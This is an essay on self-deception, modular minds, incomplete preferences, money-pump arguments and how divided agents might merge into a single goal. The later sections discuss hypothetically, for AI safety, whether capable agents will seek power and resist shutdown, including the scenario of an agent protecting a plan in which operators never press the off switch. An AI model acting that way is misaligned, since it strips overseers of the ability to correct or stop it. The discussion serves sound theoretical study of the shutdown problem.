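In the London Review of Books, Fodor argues that a mind made only of modules couldn't reason. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven and that it is ten to eleven will usually combine the two beliefs and run. If each belief were in a separate module, nothing would combine them. He concludes that the mind needs an executive that can draw inferences from any of its beliefs. Kurzban explains contradictions by supposing that beliefs are kept apart, but that separation would also prevent many useful inferences.

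Fodor also rejects Kurzban's account of how preferences depend on circumstances. Someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea. Kurzban says that modules that switch on and off can handle this more simply than a long list of preferences. Fodor replies that each item on the list would then need its own module. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, so the mind would need 1,024 modules in place of 1,024 list entries, which is no simpler.

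Modules can save work if their outputs can be added together, as the team's were in the four-needs world. But that works only when the effect of each circumstance doesn't depend on the others. How much someone wants coffee depends on whether they already have tea, so a module for coffee would need information about the tea.

The point about reasoning is harder to answer. Encapsulation can be partial, so modules could pass some of their results to a system that combines them. The model then needs to specify which results get through. Otherwise it can explain any behaviour, by assuming that modules shared information whenever a person is consistent and failed to share it whenever the person is not. Trivers's theory makes the model testable by implying that the speaking system should lack facts that would hurt the person's reputation if they showed. By that rule, Carla should easily combine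 the train time with the clock, but have trouble combining Dan's friendship with her reasons for promoting him.

### Whether the dispute is about anything

Kurzban and the anthropologist Clark Barrett had already responded to objections like these in *Modularity in cognition*. They argue that critics have attacked modern views of modularity as if they were Fodor's, and they defend a broader view. Evolutionary psychologists who hold this broader view generally call a system a module if it is specialised for some function, whether or not it is fast, automatic or cut off from other systems.

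*The modular mind and psychiatry* summarises their arguments that the whole mind consists of such systems. One mechanism can't be good at tasks that need different solutions, and a general reasoner would have too many possible actions to choose from and would often lack the information to work out from scratch what to do. Critics such as Johan Bolhuis and colleagues point to how flexible and densely interconnected the brain is. Recognising a threat, for example, probably draws on motion detection, memory and emotion together.

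Defining modules broadly, by specialised function, makes the modular mind easier to defend but doesn't help the press-secretary model much. The heart and lungs have different functions but share the same blood. Similarly, a mind could have one system specialised for choosing allies and another for explaining choices, each with full access to the other's information. The press-secretary model depends on some information not passing between such systems, and specialisation alone doesn't imply that.

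Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) give a more radical response in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*. They argue that the two sides have spent decades talking about different things. At what they call the intentional level, we describe the mind in everyday terms, with an "I" who notices, wants and decides. Fodor's modules are the parts of the mind outside that agent's control. At the functional level, which evolutionary psychologists use, there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the "I" is the product of many of them. A third level describes the physical brain.

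They compare this to vanilla ice cream, which we can describe by its taste or by the structure of the vanillin molecule. A drawing of the molecule can leave out the taste and still be complete. Likewise, asking who is in charge makes sense at the intentional level, but at the functional level no one is in charge of the mechanisms. They propose that people stop using the word "module" without saying which level it belongs to.

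This answers Fodor's demand for someone in charge, but his point about inference remains in another form. At any level, some mechanism has to combine the time of the train with the time on the clock. Their distinction also shows a weakness in the press-secretary metaphor, since a press secretary is a person with knowledge and motives, and a mechanism needn't have either. At the functional level, Kurzban claims that some mechanisms that produce explanations receive no input from some that produce actions. Researchers could test that without deciding what counts as a module or a self.

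### Bias without a divided mind

Many psychologists explain flattering beliefs by motivated reasoning, in which people want to reach a certain conclusion and search for evidence or evaluate it accordingly. This doesn't require two representations, or one part of the mind keeping the truth from another. Suppose a test of driving skill gives the right result 70 per cent of the time. A bad driver who accepts a good result, but repeats the test once after a bad one, will end up with a good result 51 per cent of the time instead of 30. She has one belief about her driving, which she reached by a single process.

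Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, objects to von Hippel and Trivers on similar grounds. He argues that nobody can believe something while knowing it to be false, and that evidence of people searching selectively for information doesn't show otherwise. He would use "self-deception" for avoiding unwelcome information and "self-bias" for slanting the information one has. In his terms, the driver who repeats the test is biased, while a driver who never takes it may be deceiving herself.

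Motivated reasoning can explain the overconfident test-takers, the debaters and the negotiators without modules. The load experiment is harder to explain this way, because people apparently returned to a harsher judgement when they couldn't spend effort on a kinder one. But a single system could produce that result by forming a quick first impression and then revising it more slowly. Stronger evidence for a divided mind would be a person whose sincere statements and private actions kept diverging, such as a manager who truly believes her company is sound and passes any test of sincerity, but keeps finding reasons to sell her own shares.

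Another explanation is that self-deceivers are their own audience. McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, argue that von Hippel and Trivers neglect the moral discomfort of deceiving and the question of whether self-deceptive speech is credible. They propose that people use their own words and actions to signal to themselves what kind of person they are. That would explain why some affirmations sound like rituals, and why self-deceivers often seem not to believe what they say. If the purpose were to convince others, self-deceivers should rarely give that impression.

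George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had found something like self-signalling in 1984. They asked 38 people to hold an arm in cold water, then told some that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise and others that they tolerate it for less time. When the participants repeated the test after exercise, most changed how long they held out in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Only nine admitted trying to. Most of those who denied it concluded that their hearts were healthy, but few of those who admitted it did. Holding an arm in water can't change the state of the heart, so the shift could only offer reassurance, and it did so mainly for people who didn't recognise what they were doing.

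### Rival goals or withheld facts

Carla's mind is mostly free of internal conflict because its parts rarely favour incompatible actions. One part leads her to promote a friend and another leads her to condemn favouritism in others, and she can do both. The two parts imply contradictory views of how promotions should work, but they fit together well as strategies.

The test for a selfish part was to give it the missing information and see whether its behaviour changed. If the speaking part of Carla's mind learned about the 3 points for friendship and kept defending the promotion, but lied less convincingly, its goal would be to protect her reputation, and its ignorance would be part of a division of labour. If it stopped defending the promotion and pushed her to choose Ed, her mind would contain a real conflict between fairness and loyalty, which that ignorance had kept hidden.

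Batson's mirror experiment gives some support to the second possibility. The raffle tickets were the same when participants faced a mirror, but those who flipped the coin now assigned the better task fairly. If they had cared only about appearing fair, a mirror should have changed little, since the stranger still wouldn't know how they had decided. So at least some people seem to want to be fair as well as to get the tickets, though the evidence comes from a handful of coin flippers.

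Huang and Bargh (2011) suggest that programs for pursuing particular goals guided behaviour before any central self evolved, and that these programs still operate on their own in ways that can "deceive" the individual. Someone who has decided to save money might keep finding reasons to visit a shop because an older goal, such as impressing a potential partner, is still active. On this account, the false reasons are a by-product of the conflict between goals, and could arise even if natural selection never favoured them for fooling anyone.

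Who benefits from self-deception depends on the case. In the persuasion experiments, overconfident people gain an advantage over those they persuade. If everyone becomes overconfident, the advantage disappears. Suppose every job applicant deserves 60 points and claims 70, and employers learn to subtract 10. Each applicant then gets 60, but one who honestly claimed 60 would get only 50, so each still has a reason to exaggerate. When the negotiators failed to settle, both sides lost money.

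A belief can also benefit a person's genes while harming the person. A man who overestimates his strength may intimidate rivals, have more children and die young in a fight. Trivers's theory is about this kind of benefit, but the experiments measure money, persuasion and ratings of fairness. They can show that self-deception is sometimes useful to the individual, but not that it evolved for that purpose. In the raffle-ticket and cold-water experiments, it had no obvious benefit to the genes.

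If Trivers is right, ignorance is useful because people can't fully control what their faces and voices reveal. Someone with full control would do better to hold accurate beliefs and decide separately what to say. Writing removes most of those signs, so people should deceive themselves less when they expect to persuade someone by letter than in person. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, the participants who expected to persuade someone expected to do it face to face, so a version with written messages would be a useful test.

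## A trader governed by a committee: incomplete preferences and the money pump

A mind whose parts want different things can lose to others who notice the division and exploit it through trades. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI argue that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it had a single utility function, because otherwise somebody could use it as a money pump. If they are right, capable minds will not have rival goals, or at least will not show them in their behaviour.

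Suppose a trader consists of two subagents, each of which scores anything the trader might hold. Option A is worth 10 to the first subagent and 2 to the second, written (10, 2). A slightly worse version, A-minus, is worth (9, 1), and option B is worth (2, 10). The trader prefers one option to another if at least one subagent gains from the change and neither loses. It therefore prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B, or between B and A-minus.

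Now suppose the trader accepts any swap unless it prefers what it already has. It starts with A. An exploiter offers it B for A, and then A-minus for B. It accepts both offers and ends up with (9, 1) when it could have kept (10, 2). The exploiter can continue with B-minus at (1, 9) and then an even worse version of A at (8, 0), so every two swaps lower both scores by 1. A trader that flipped a coin over each swap would still lose points, but half as fast.

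This pump depends on pairs of options the trader can't rank and on what the trader does when it faces such a pair. It doesn't require cyclic preferences.

### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the usual argument that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies. People who make the argument often add that such agents are likely to seek power and resist being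 switched off.

The best-known theorem in this family, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent acts in this way if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Write $X \succeq Y$ when the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Two of the conditions are

$$\text{completeness: } X \succeq Y \text{ or } Y \succeq X \text{, for every } X \text{ and } Y$$

$$\text{transitivity: if } X \succeq Y \text{ and } Y \succeq Z \text{, then } X \succeq Z$$

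The trader's preferences are transitive, but they aren't complete, because swapping A for B, or B for A, makes one subagent worse off. The other two axioms, independence and continuity, concern lotteries.

A utility function can't represent the trader's lack of preference between A and B by giving them the same number. B and A-minus would also need the same number, so A and A-minus would too, although the trader prefers A to A-minus. Thornley describes a test that separates indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot settles the choice. If we improve A to (10.5, 2.5), the second subagent still favours B, so the trader still has no preference between them.

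Thornley objects that the theorems people cite either assume completeness or concern something else. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the later theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey all assume completeness, and none is about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with certain inconsistent beliefs will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. Steve Omohundro claimed in 2007 to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern result from an absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley says he overlooked completeness and so assumed that any transitive ranking covers every pair of options.

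That leaves money-pump arguments for completeness. These depend on an agent's preferences and on assumptions about how it chooses when those preferences don't settle the matter. The first trader, for example, was assumed to accept a swap when it had no preference.

### A committee with vetoes

The trader can instead refuse every swap that would lower either subagent's score. When it holds A, the first subagent vetoes B and both veto A-minus, so it keeps A. No series of trades can leave this trader worse off, because no swap it accepts lowers either score.

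John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, proposed committees of this kind in 2019 as a model of agents that have no utility function but still can't be exploited. He has since changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign a contract that gives them one shared goal. The committee resists the pump whether or not they are right about that.

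What the committee ends up with depends on its history. Suppose it starts with something worth (1, 1). It takes whichever of A and B it is offered first, and then always refuses to trade it for the other. Two committees with identical members can therefore end up with different things because the same offers came in a different order.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Suppose the scores are coins held by two people who trade with each other. The market holds 12 coins in total in both A and B, so the two states look the same from outside. But the market will never move from one to the other, because one of the traders would have to give away 8 coins. What the market buys next may well depend on which trader is richer, and therefore on what happened earlier.

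To apply the veto, the committee needs to know only what it holds and what is on offer. But the veto misses some gains. Suppose the trader could swap A for B and then B for something worth (12, 4), which both subagents prefer to A. A committee that votes on each swap separately blocks the first one, so it would have to vote on the whole sequence to get the gain. The veto also can't help a committee that holds nothing choose between A and B, because there is nothing for it to keep.

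### Several utility functions in place of one

Economists have studied preferences like these since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann examined expected utility without assuming completeness. He showed that, under fairly mild conditions, some utility function still agrees with every preference the agent has. For the trader, the sum of the two subagents' scores is one such function. A scores 12 and A-minus scores 10, which matches the trader's preference for A. But B also scores 12, so the function adds a preference for B over A-minus that the trader doesn't have.

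Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave an exact version in 2004. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the other conditions, there is a set of utility functions $U$ such that

$$X \succeq Y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)] \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

Here $E[u(X)]$ is the expected utility of X according to the function $u$. Each function is like a committee member, and the agent prefers a change only when no member objects. The members can also differ in their beliefs. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. He obtained a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize can depend on the circumstances in which the agent receives it.

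With a finite list of options, the committee is easy to build. For each pair the agent can't rank, the committee has two members. Each member is a complete ranking of all the options that respects the agent's existing preferences, and the two rank the pair in opposite orders. Two members are enough for the trader. One ranks A first, then A-minus, then B, and the other ranks B first, then A, then A-minus. Both put A above A-minus, but they disagree about how B compares with each, which the trader leaves open.

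This construction works whether or not the agent has any subagents. A device with one stored instruction, to trade A-minus for A and refuse every other trade, behaves exactly like the committee when these are the only three options. The number of members isn't fixed either, because a third member that scores every option at the average of the other two would never object to a swap they both accept, and so would never change a decision. So incomplete preferences alone don't show that a mind contains subagents.

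The committee model predicts that a committee holding (5, 5) will unanimously accept a fair coin flip between A and B, even though the committee would refuse either one if offered it directly. The flip is worth (6, 6) on average, which is better for every member than (5, 5). But whichever way the coin lands, one member will wish the committee had kept what it had.

### Remembering what the trader turned down

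Thornley proposes a different way to escape the money pump. The agent follows a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. A trader with this policy may swap A for B, since it has no preference between them. It will then refuse to swap B for A-minus, because it likes A-minus less than the A it gave up.

Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided those preferences are transitive and the agent knows in advance what choices are coming. Suppose the agent can keep X or give it up for a later choice between Y and Z. It will give up X only if it expects to end up with something no worse. If Y is worse than X, the policy then requires the agent to choose Z. The agent can't prefer Y to Z, because transitivity would then make Z worse than X too, and the agent would not have given up X. In the example, X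 is A, Y is A-minus and Z is B.

Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The rule applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent looks at the plans that are still open and that its preferences allow, and picks any that did not lose to another plan earlier. The trader starts with three plans, which end in A, B and A-minus. The A-minus plan loses to the A plan. After the first swap, only B and A-minus are left and neither beats the other, but the earlier defeat still counts against A-minus, so the trader keeps B.

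Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. The rule also avoids one weakness of the swap-by-swap veto. If the trader can reach (12, 4) by way of B, keeping A is worse than the plan of trading through to (12, 4), so the trader won't stay at A. It might still stop at B, because neither B nor (12, 4) is better than the other.

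Unlike the veto, the rule requires memory. A trader has to record the options it has turned down, although it can delete any that another option on the record beats. An agent with one utility function therefore needs to store only one number, the highest utility it has passed up. The two-subagent trader's record can keep growing, since it may turn down many options that can't be ranked against each other. A trader that forgets its record can be money-pumped again.

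### Gustafsson's forcing pump

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the opposite conclusion in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), that all the axioms of expected utility theory are requirements of rationality. He grants that the familiar pumps are weak, even against agents whose preferences run in a cycle. Suppose you like your coffee sweet but can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and when you can't taste the difference you prefer less sugar. You then prefer one lump to two and two to three, but you prefer three to one because you can taste that difference. An exploiter who finds you with one lump hopes to swap it for three, then swap the three for two, and then sell you back the one-lump cup for a cent. If you know the plan, you will realise that accepting two lumps leads to paying for one. You prefer three lumps to that, so you make the first swap, refuse the second, and lose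 nothing.

Gustafsson fixes this by putting the payment first. The exploiter offers to leave you alone with your one lump if you pay a cent now. If you refuse, he will offer you two lumps, and if you refuse those, three. At the last offer you would take three lumps over one. Knowing that, at the second offer you would take two over three. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave you with two lumps, and you prefer one lump even after paying the cent. So foresight leads you to pay, although you could have kept your lump for nothing by refusing all three offers.

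He uses a similar design against incomplete preferences. He accepts that the pump with A, B and A-minus doesn't force the trader to lose, because the trader is free to refuse either swap. He also accepts that a careful trader would refuse the first swap, because it might lead to A-minus, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A.

But another exploiter can use that caution. The trader holds A and knows that he will make four offers for it in turn, and that the dealing ends as soon as it accepts one. He will offer A-minus (9, 1), then the still worse version of A (8, 0), then B (2, 10), and finally B-minus (1, 9). The cautious trader reasons backwards:

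- At the fourth offer it has no preference between A and B-minus, so it might end up with either.
- At the third offer, going on might therefore lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B. So it would take B.
- At the second offer the choice is really between (8, 0) and B. It has no preference, so it might take either.
- At the first offer, going on might lead to (8, 0), which is worse than A-minus, and can't lead to anything better than A-minus. So it takes A-minus.

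It ends with (9, 1), but it would have had (10, 2) if it had refused all four offers. The table shows how each kind of trader does against the two pumps.

| Trader | Result of the two-swap pump | Result of the four-offer pump |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any swap unless it prefers what it has | A-minus | B |
| Committee with vetoes | A | A |
| Never takes anything worse than what it turned down | A or B | A or B |
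| Cautious, and ignores the past | A | A-minus |

The third trader escapes the second pump because it can predict its own later choices. It won't take B-minus after turning down B, or (8, 0) after turning down A-minus. Continuing past the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B, so it has no reason to settle for A-minus.

Gustafsson rejects this way out because he holds that what is rational at any point depends only on what can still happen. By the time the trader chooses between B and A-minus, A is gone, and having once had it is a sunk cost. Consider two traders who hold B, one of whom received it as a gift while the other gave up A for it. They face the same future, but under this rule only the second has to refuse A-minus. He would also object to a fixed habit of keeping what you hold. If both options are rationally permissible at the last offer, being sure that you will pick one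 doesn't make the other irrational.

I don't think the sunk-cost objection hurts the case for the trader much. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice because attending to them makes people choose options they like less. The trader has no preference between B and A-minus, so it gives up nothing by basing the choice on its past, and doing so protects it from a loss.

The disagreement is also partly about which question the arguments are meant to answer. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and says it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. Thornley asks what capable artificial agents will do. A designer has to ask a third question, whether complete preferences are worth the resources they take to build. If one trade in a thousand is a pump that loses 1 point, then a design that prevents the loss but uses up more than 0.001 points per trade loses more than it saves. Gustafsson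 also answers the worry that no limited mind could rank every pair of options. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any of them with a small procedure, and a mind could rank options in a similar way. It's less clear where the trader would get such a procedure, since it would have to set how many points for the second subagent make up for one point lost by the first.

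### Whether the trader ends up with one goal anyway

A trader with a memory may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. At the start it has no preference between B and A-minus, but once it has given up A for B, it will always choose B over A-minus. To an observer who saw only these trades, it would look like an agent that counts the second subagent's score double and so values A at 14, B at 22 and A-minus at 11. A copy that kept A would look like an agent that counts the first subagent's score double. No single utility function fits both copies unless A and B are tied, and the test with the improved version of A rules that out. An observer would need to see more than one run to discover this.

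Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and thinks it rests on a confusion. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay in one direction with a bucket of water in another. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along. He also proves that if the agent doesn't know what offers lie ahead, it can still choose any of the options that it can't rank against each other and that no other option beats. A and B meet that condition as long as nothing better than either one turns up.

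A commenter on his article argues that this only moves the narrowing to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they are useful but don't resist being switched off. This might work for the same reason that the committee won't pay to swap A for B, or B for A. An agent with a similar preferential gap between staying on and being switched off would have no reason to spend effort bringing about either. The reply's objection is that such an agent might, despite its initial gap, pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then protect that plan from its operators.

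Another difficulty is that any trader maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the trader's whole history. For example, the committee maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it refused all harmful swaps and 0 to every other history. Saying that an agent acts as if it had one utility function then rules out no behaviour. The claim becomes substantive if the function can depend only on results, such as final holdings. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), also by Wentworth, restricts the function in this way by assuming a world without chance and an agent that cares about the state of the world at one final time.

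Some writers think that capable agents needn't fit the restriction. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent can have preferences about its own actions as well as their results, and claims that such agents can in theory be as competitive as we like. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version of the original argument, in which agents are under pressure to change but nothing is proved about where they will end up. That seems to fit the first trader, which loses points until something about it changes. Adopting a single goal would stop the loss, but so would adding a veto or a memory.

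### Choosing without settling the conflict

In most of these arguments, an unresolved conflict is a hazard. In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), the philosopher Isaac Levi argues that a perfectly rational agent may have to make decisions without resolving its conflicts. On the usual view, a rational person has settled every conflict of values by the time they choose, or settles it by choosing. Levi discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He has to do one or the other, but Levi says he needn't think his choice is best, all things considered. If he has no grounds for ranking the two, making up a ranking doesn't make him more rational.

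Levi applies this to a well-known puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn contains 1 red ball, 89 white and 10 blue, and someone draws one at random. In the first situation, you choose between a sure million dollars and a gamble that pays nothing on red, a million on white and five million on blue. In the second, you choose between a gamble that pays a million on red or blue and one that pays five million on blue only. Many sensible people take the sure million in the first situation and the five-million gamble in the second.

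No single utility function allows this if the person strictly prefers what they choose. Within each situation, a white ball pays the same whichever option you take, so only the other eleven balls matter. On those balls, the safer option pays the same in both situations, and so does the riskier one. In both situations, then, the safer option is better if the first million is worth more than ten times as much to you as the next four million, and if it's better in one, it's better in the other.

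Levi suggests that such people may not know whether the ratio is above or below ten. We can think of each person as a committee in which one member puts it at 12 and another at 8. The members disagree in both situations, so expected utility doesn't give the person a preference, and they choose by some other consideration, such as the worst that could happen. In the first situation the gamble might pay nothing, so they take the sure million. In the second, both options might pay nothing, so they compare the next worst results, a million for one option and five million for the other, and choose the five million.

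Taken literally, this rule implies that if the five-million gamble cost one cent, the person should switch to the other option and give up a chance at four million dollars more. The gamble's worst result would then be losing a cent, which is worse than nothing. I doubt many people would switch. But Levi needs only the general claim that some further consideration can guide a choice when values conflict, not this particular rule.

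A similar rule would protect the trader. When its subagents disagree, it would judge each option by the lowest score either subagent gives it. That score is 2 for both A and B, so the trader may swap one for the other. It is 1 for A-minus, so the trader refuses to give up B for A-minus, and it doesn't need a memory to do so. But the rule compares one subagent's points with the other's, so it needs a common scale, which the veto does not. It also settles nearly every choice between two options. For example, the trader now accepts the improved A at (10.5, 2.5) in place of B. It therefore behaves much like an agent with complete preferences, even if, as Levi would say, the conflict behind its choices is still there.

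Levi thinks the same standards apply to groups as to individuals. He sees Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting as a reason to let groups act with their conflicts unresolved. Arrow's conditions rule out every way of settling a conflict between citizens, and the contradiction arises because Arrow requires society to settle it anyway. The committee with vetoes doesn't have to settle its conflicts. It makes any swap that all its members want, it ignores irrelevant options and the size of each member's numbers, and no member can force a swap on the others, but it leaves A and B unranked.

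Levi doesn't recommend leaving every conflict unresolved. If a society has good grounds for comparing one person's gains with another's, it can settle the conflict before it chooses, and he isn't convinced that we should always avoid such comparisons.

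## Two drives that could merge: when a divided agent would give itself one goal

A committee whose members each have a veto can't lose points to a money pump, but it can get stuck. Suppose a mind has two drives, and its present situation is worth 4 to each, written (4, 4). Option X is worth (10, 2) and option Y is worth (2, 10). The first drive vetoes Y, the second vetoes X, and the mind stays at (4, 4).

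The drives could instead agree to toss a fair coin, taking X on heads and Y on tails. Each would then get 6 on average, so both would accept this change to the arbitration procedure. The agreement has to be binding because, if the coin lands on heads, the second drive would rather use its veto and keep 4 than accept 2.

Sometimes the drives don't need to flip a coin. If X comes up on one day and Y on the next, and each day starts again from (4, 4), they can accept both options and end with 12 each, instead of the 8 each they would get by vetoing both. They could also agree to accept every change that raises the sum of their scores. A mind that follows this rule in all its later choices has merged its drives into one goal, which is to raise that sum.

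### From single bargains to a single goal

Nate Soares used a similar case to change John Wentworth's mind about committees. In Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a market consists of two traders, Alice and Bob. It refuses a trade in which Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, because Alice objects, and one in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms, because Bob objects. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would break even, and she could give him one of the peppers. Soares argues that capable traders who want peppers would find a way to do this. Even if they couldn't give each other goods, they could agree in advance to accept whichever lopsided trade came along.

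A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes what the merged goal must look like. It assumes that each party and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2$$

(A constant can be added without affecting any choice.) To see why, imagine a third option, Z, worth (6, 6) for certain. Each drive is indifferent between Z and the coin toss, so the merged mind must be too. It maximises expected utility, so it must value the toss, and therefore Z, halfway between X and Y. Multiplying the two scores would break this rule, because X and Y would each get 20 and Z would get 36. Adding them with equal weights gives 12 for all three options.

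The theorem leaves the weights open, but in this example only equal weights allow a compromise. If the first drive's score counts for even slightly more, the merged mind always takes X, and the second drive would not have agreed to merge. Equal weights make X and Y tie, so the coin has to decide between them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's formula gives no reason to toss the coin, because it rates the toss no higher than taking X. The second drive, however, rates the toss at 6 and X at 2.

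Omohundro (2008) similarly argued that machines that improve themselves will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript from his website, gives the example of a chess machine whose owners also want it to play checkers. The machine needs some way to weigh one game against the other.

Suppose a machine's checkers program runs slowly in the morning, so a game of checkers takes as long as three games of chess, but in the evening it takes only as long as one. The machine's morning routine prefers checkers and its evening routine prefers chess. By moving one game of checkers from morning to evening, the machine could play three more games of chess in the morning and one fewer in the evening, a gain of two. Only a machine that uses the same exchange rate between the two games all day will reliably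 find such gains. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) even claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture.

Gains like these give a system a reason to use one exchange rate, but they don't determine which rate. The system must also be able to obtain them. Wentworth's character in the dialogue remarks that no argument will get the pancreas and the thalamus to trade energy. Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps.

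### Pizza by contract

*Why Not Subagents?* applies the argument to incomplete preferences. John and David share a pizza, starting with cheese. Three times, someone offers to swap their current pizza for one chosen at random, and either of them can veto the swap. Both like sausage best and cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. So if they have mushroom, John blocks a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David blocks a swap for pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

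The contract is that John stops blocking the first swap and David stops blocking the second. If each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, the results in 125 typical evenings are:

| Topping | Worth to David | Worth to John | Vetoes | Both vetoes waived | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
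| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Waiving both vetoes helps John more than David, because the pair then get anchovy less often. If offers of pepperoni were much more common, David could lose. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomise the contract. John always waives his veto, and a random draw at the start commits David, with probability 7/9, to waiving his. Anchovy is then as common as it was without a contract, and on six evenings out of 125 the pair get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both gain, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

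The proof extends this trick to any finite set of options. Whenever a system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, some randomised contract makes the worse of the two less likely and the better one more likely. Only a system with no such set of three options has nothing left to gain from these contracts, and its preferences fit a single utility function. That function can give the same value to options the system still can't rank.

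In the pizza example, each person's average score rises from 3.024 to 3.072, or about 1.6 per cent, whereas the coin toss between X and Y raised each drive's score by 50 per cent. The pressure on a divided system to adopt a single goal therefore depends on how often its parts block each other and how much they lose when that happens.

In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley argues that the pressure to merge may not exist. A system that plans ahead can accept the anchovy as a step toward the pepperoni without completing its preferences, like a trader that follows Petersen's rule. A system that doesn't plan ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

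That leaves short-sighted systems with a far-sighted designer, which could be a person, evolution or a training process. Thornley points out that the designer gains only if some opportunities are more common than others. Suppose the system must pick A or B. Half the time, picking B would later lead to an improved A, and the other half, picking A would later lead to an improved B. The system then misses the improvement half the time whatever it picks. If the first case occurs 60 per cent of the time, a designer who makes the system always pick B reduces the misses to 40 per cent.

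Thornley also admits a weakness in his position. A system that prefers X to Y will resist a change that reverses the preference, because after the change it would choose what it now likes less. A system with no preference between them has no such reason to resist acquiring one, so it might drift into having a single goal without any pressure to do so.

### Keeping the bargain

The coin toss fails if the losing drive can still use its veto afterwards. Repetition can replace a binding contract if the drives are patient enough. Suppose the choice between X, Y and the status quo comes up every day, and breaking the agreement once brings back the vetoes for good. A drive that loses the toss gives up 2 points today by accepting the result, and gains 2 points on average every day after that. If it counts each day $\delta$ times as much as the day before, it will accept the result when

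$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 2, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A hunger that cares only about the next meal would break the agreement. Minsky noticed something like this in people who promise themselves rewards for working. In a passage of *The Society of Mind* quoted by Sotala in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, he writes that we don't always keep these bargains, and then promise ourselves a larger reward or even deceive ourselves. A program that can rewrite its own code can delete the veto before tossing the coin, so self-improving machines are more likely than brains to merge their goals.

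The drives also have to agree on how to weight the coin. Both prefer any coin that gives X between a quarter and three quarters of the time to the status quo, but each wants it weighted in its own favour. If both hold out for the best possible terms, they won't reach a deal. Soares concedes that utilities alone can't settle this and that the parties also need a shared idea of what is fair. He suggests giving each party the midpoint between its best and worst acceptable deals. Here each drive's acceptable deals range from 4 to 8, so each gets 6, which means a 50/50 coin.

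### Drives that exaggerate

A merged mind needs to know how much each drive values each option. If it adds up what the drives report, the first drive can claim that X is worth 20 to it, and X will beat Y by 22 to 12. Richard Ngo raises this problem in his 2025 essay *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, which proposes understanding agents as coalitions of smaller agents. A weighted sum rewards members for misreporting what they want, so he favours procedures that give them reasons to be honest, even if the coalition then doesn't behave like a single maximiser.

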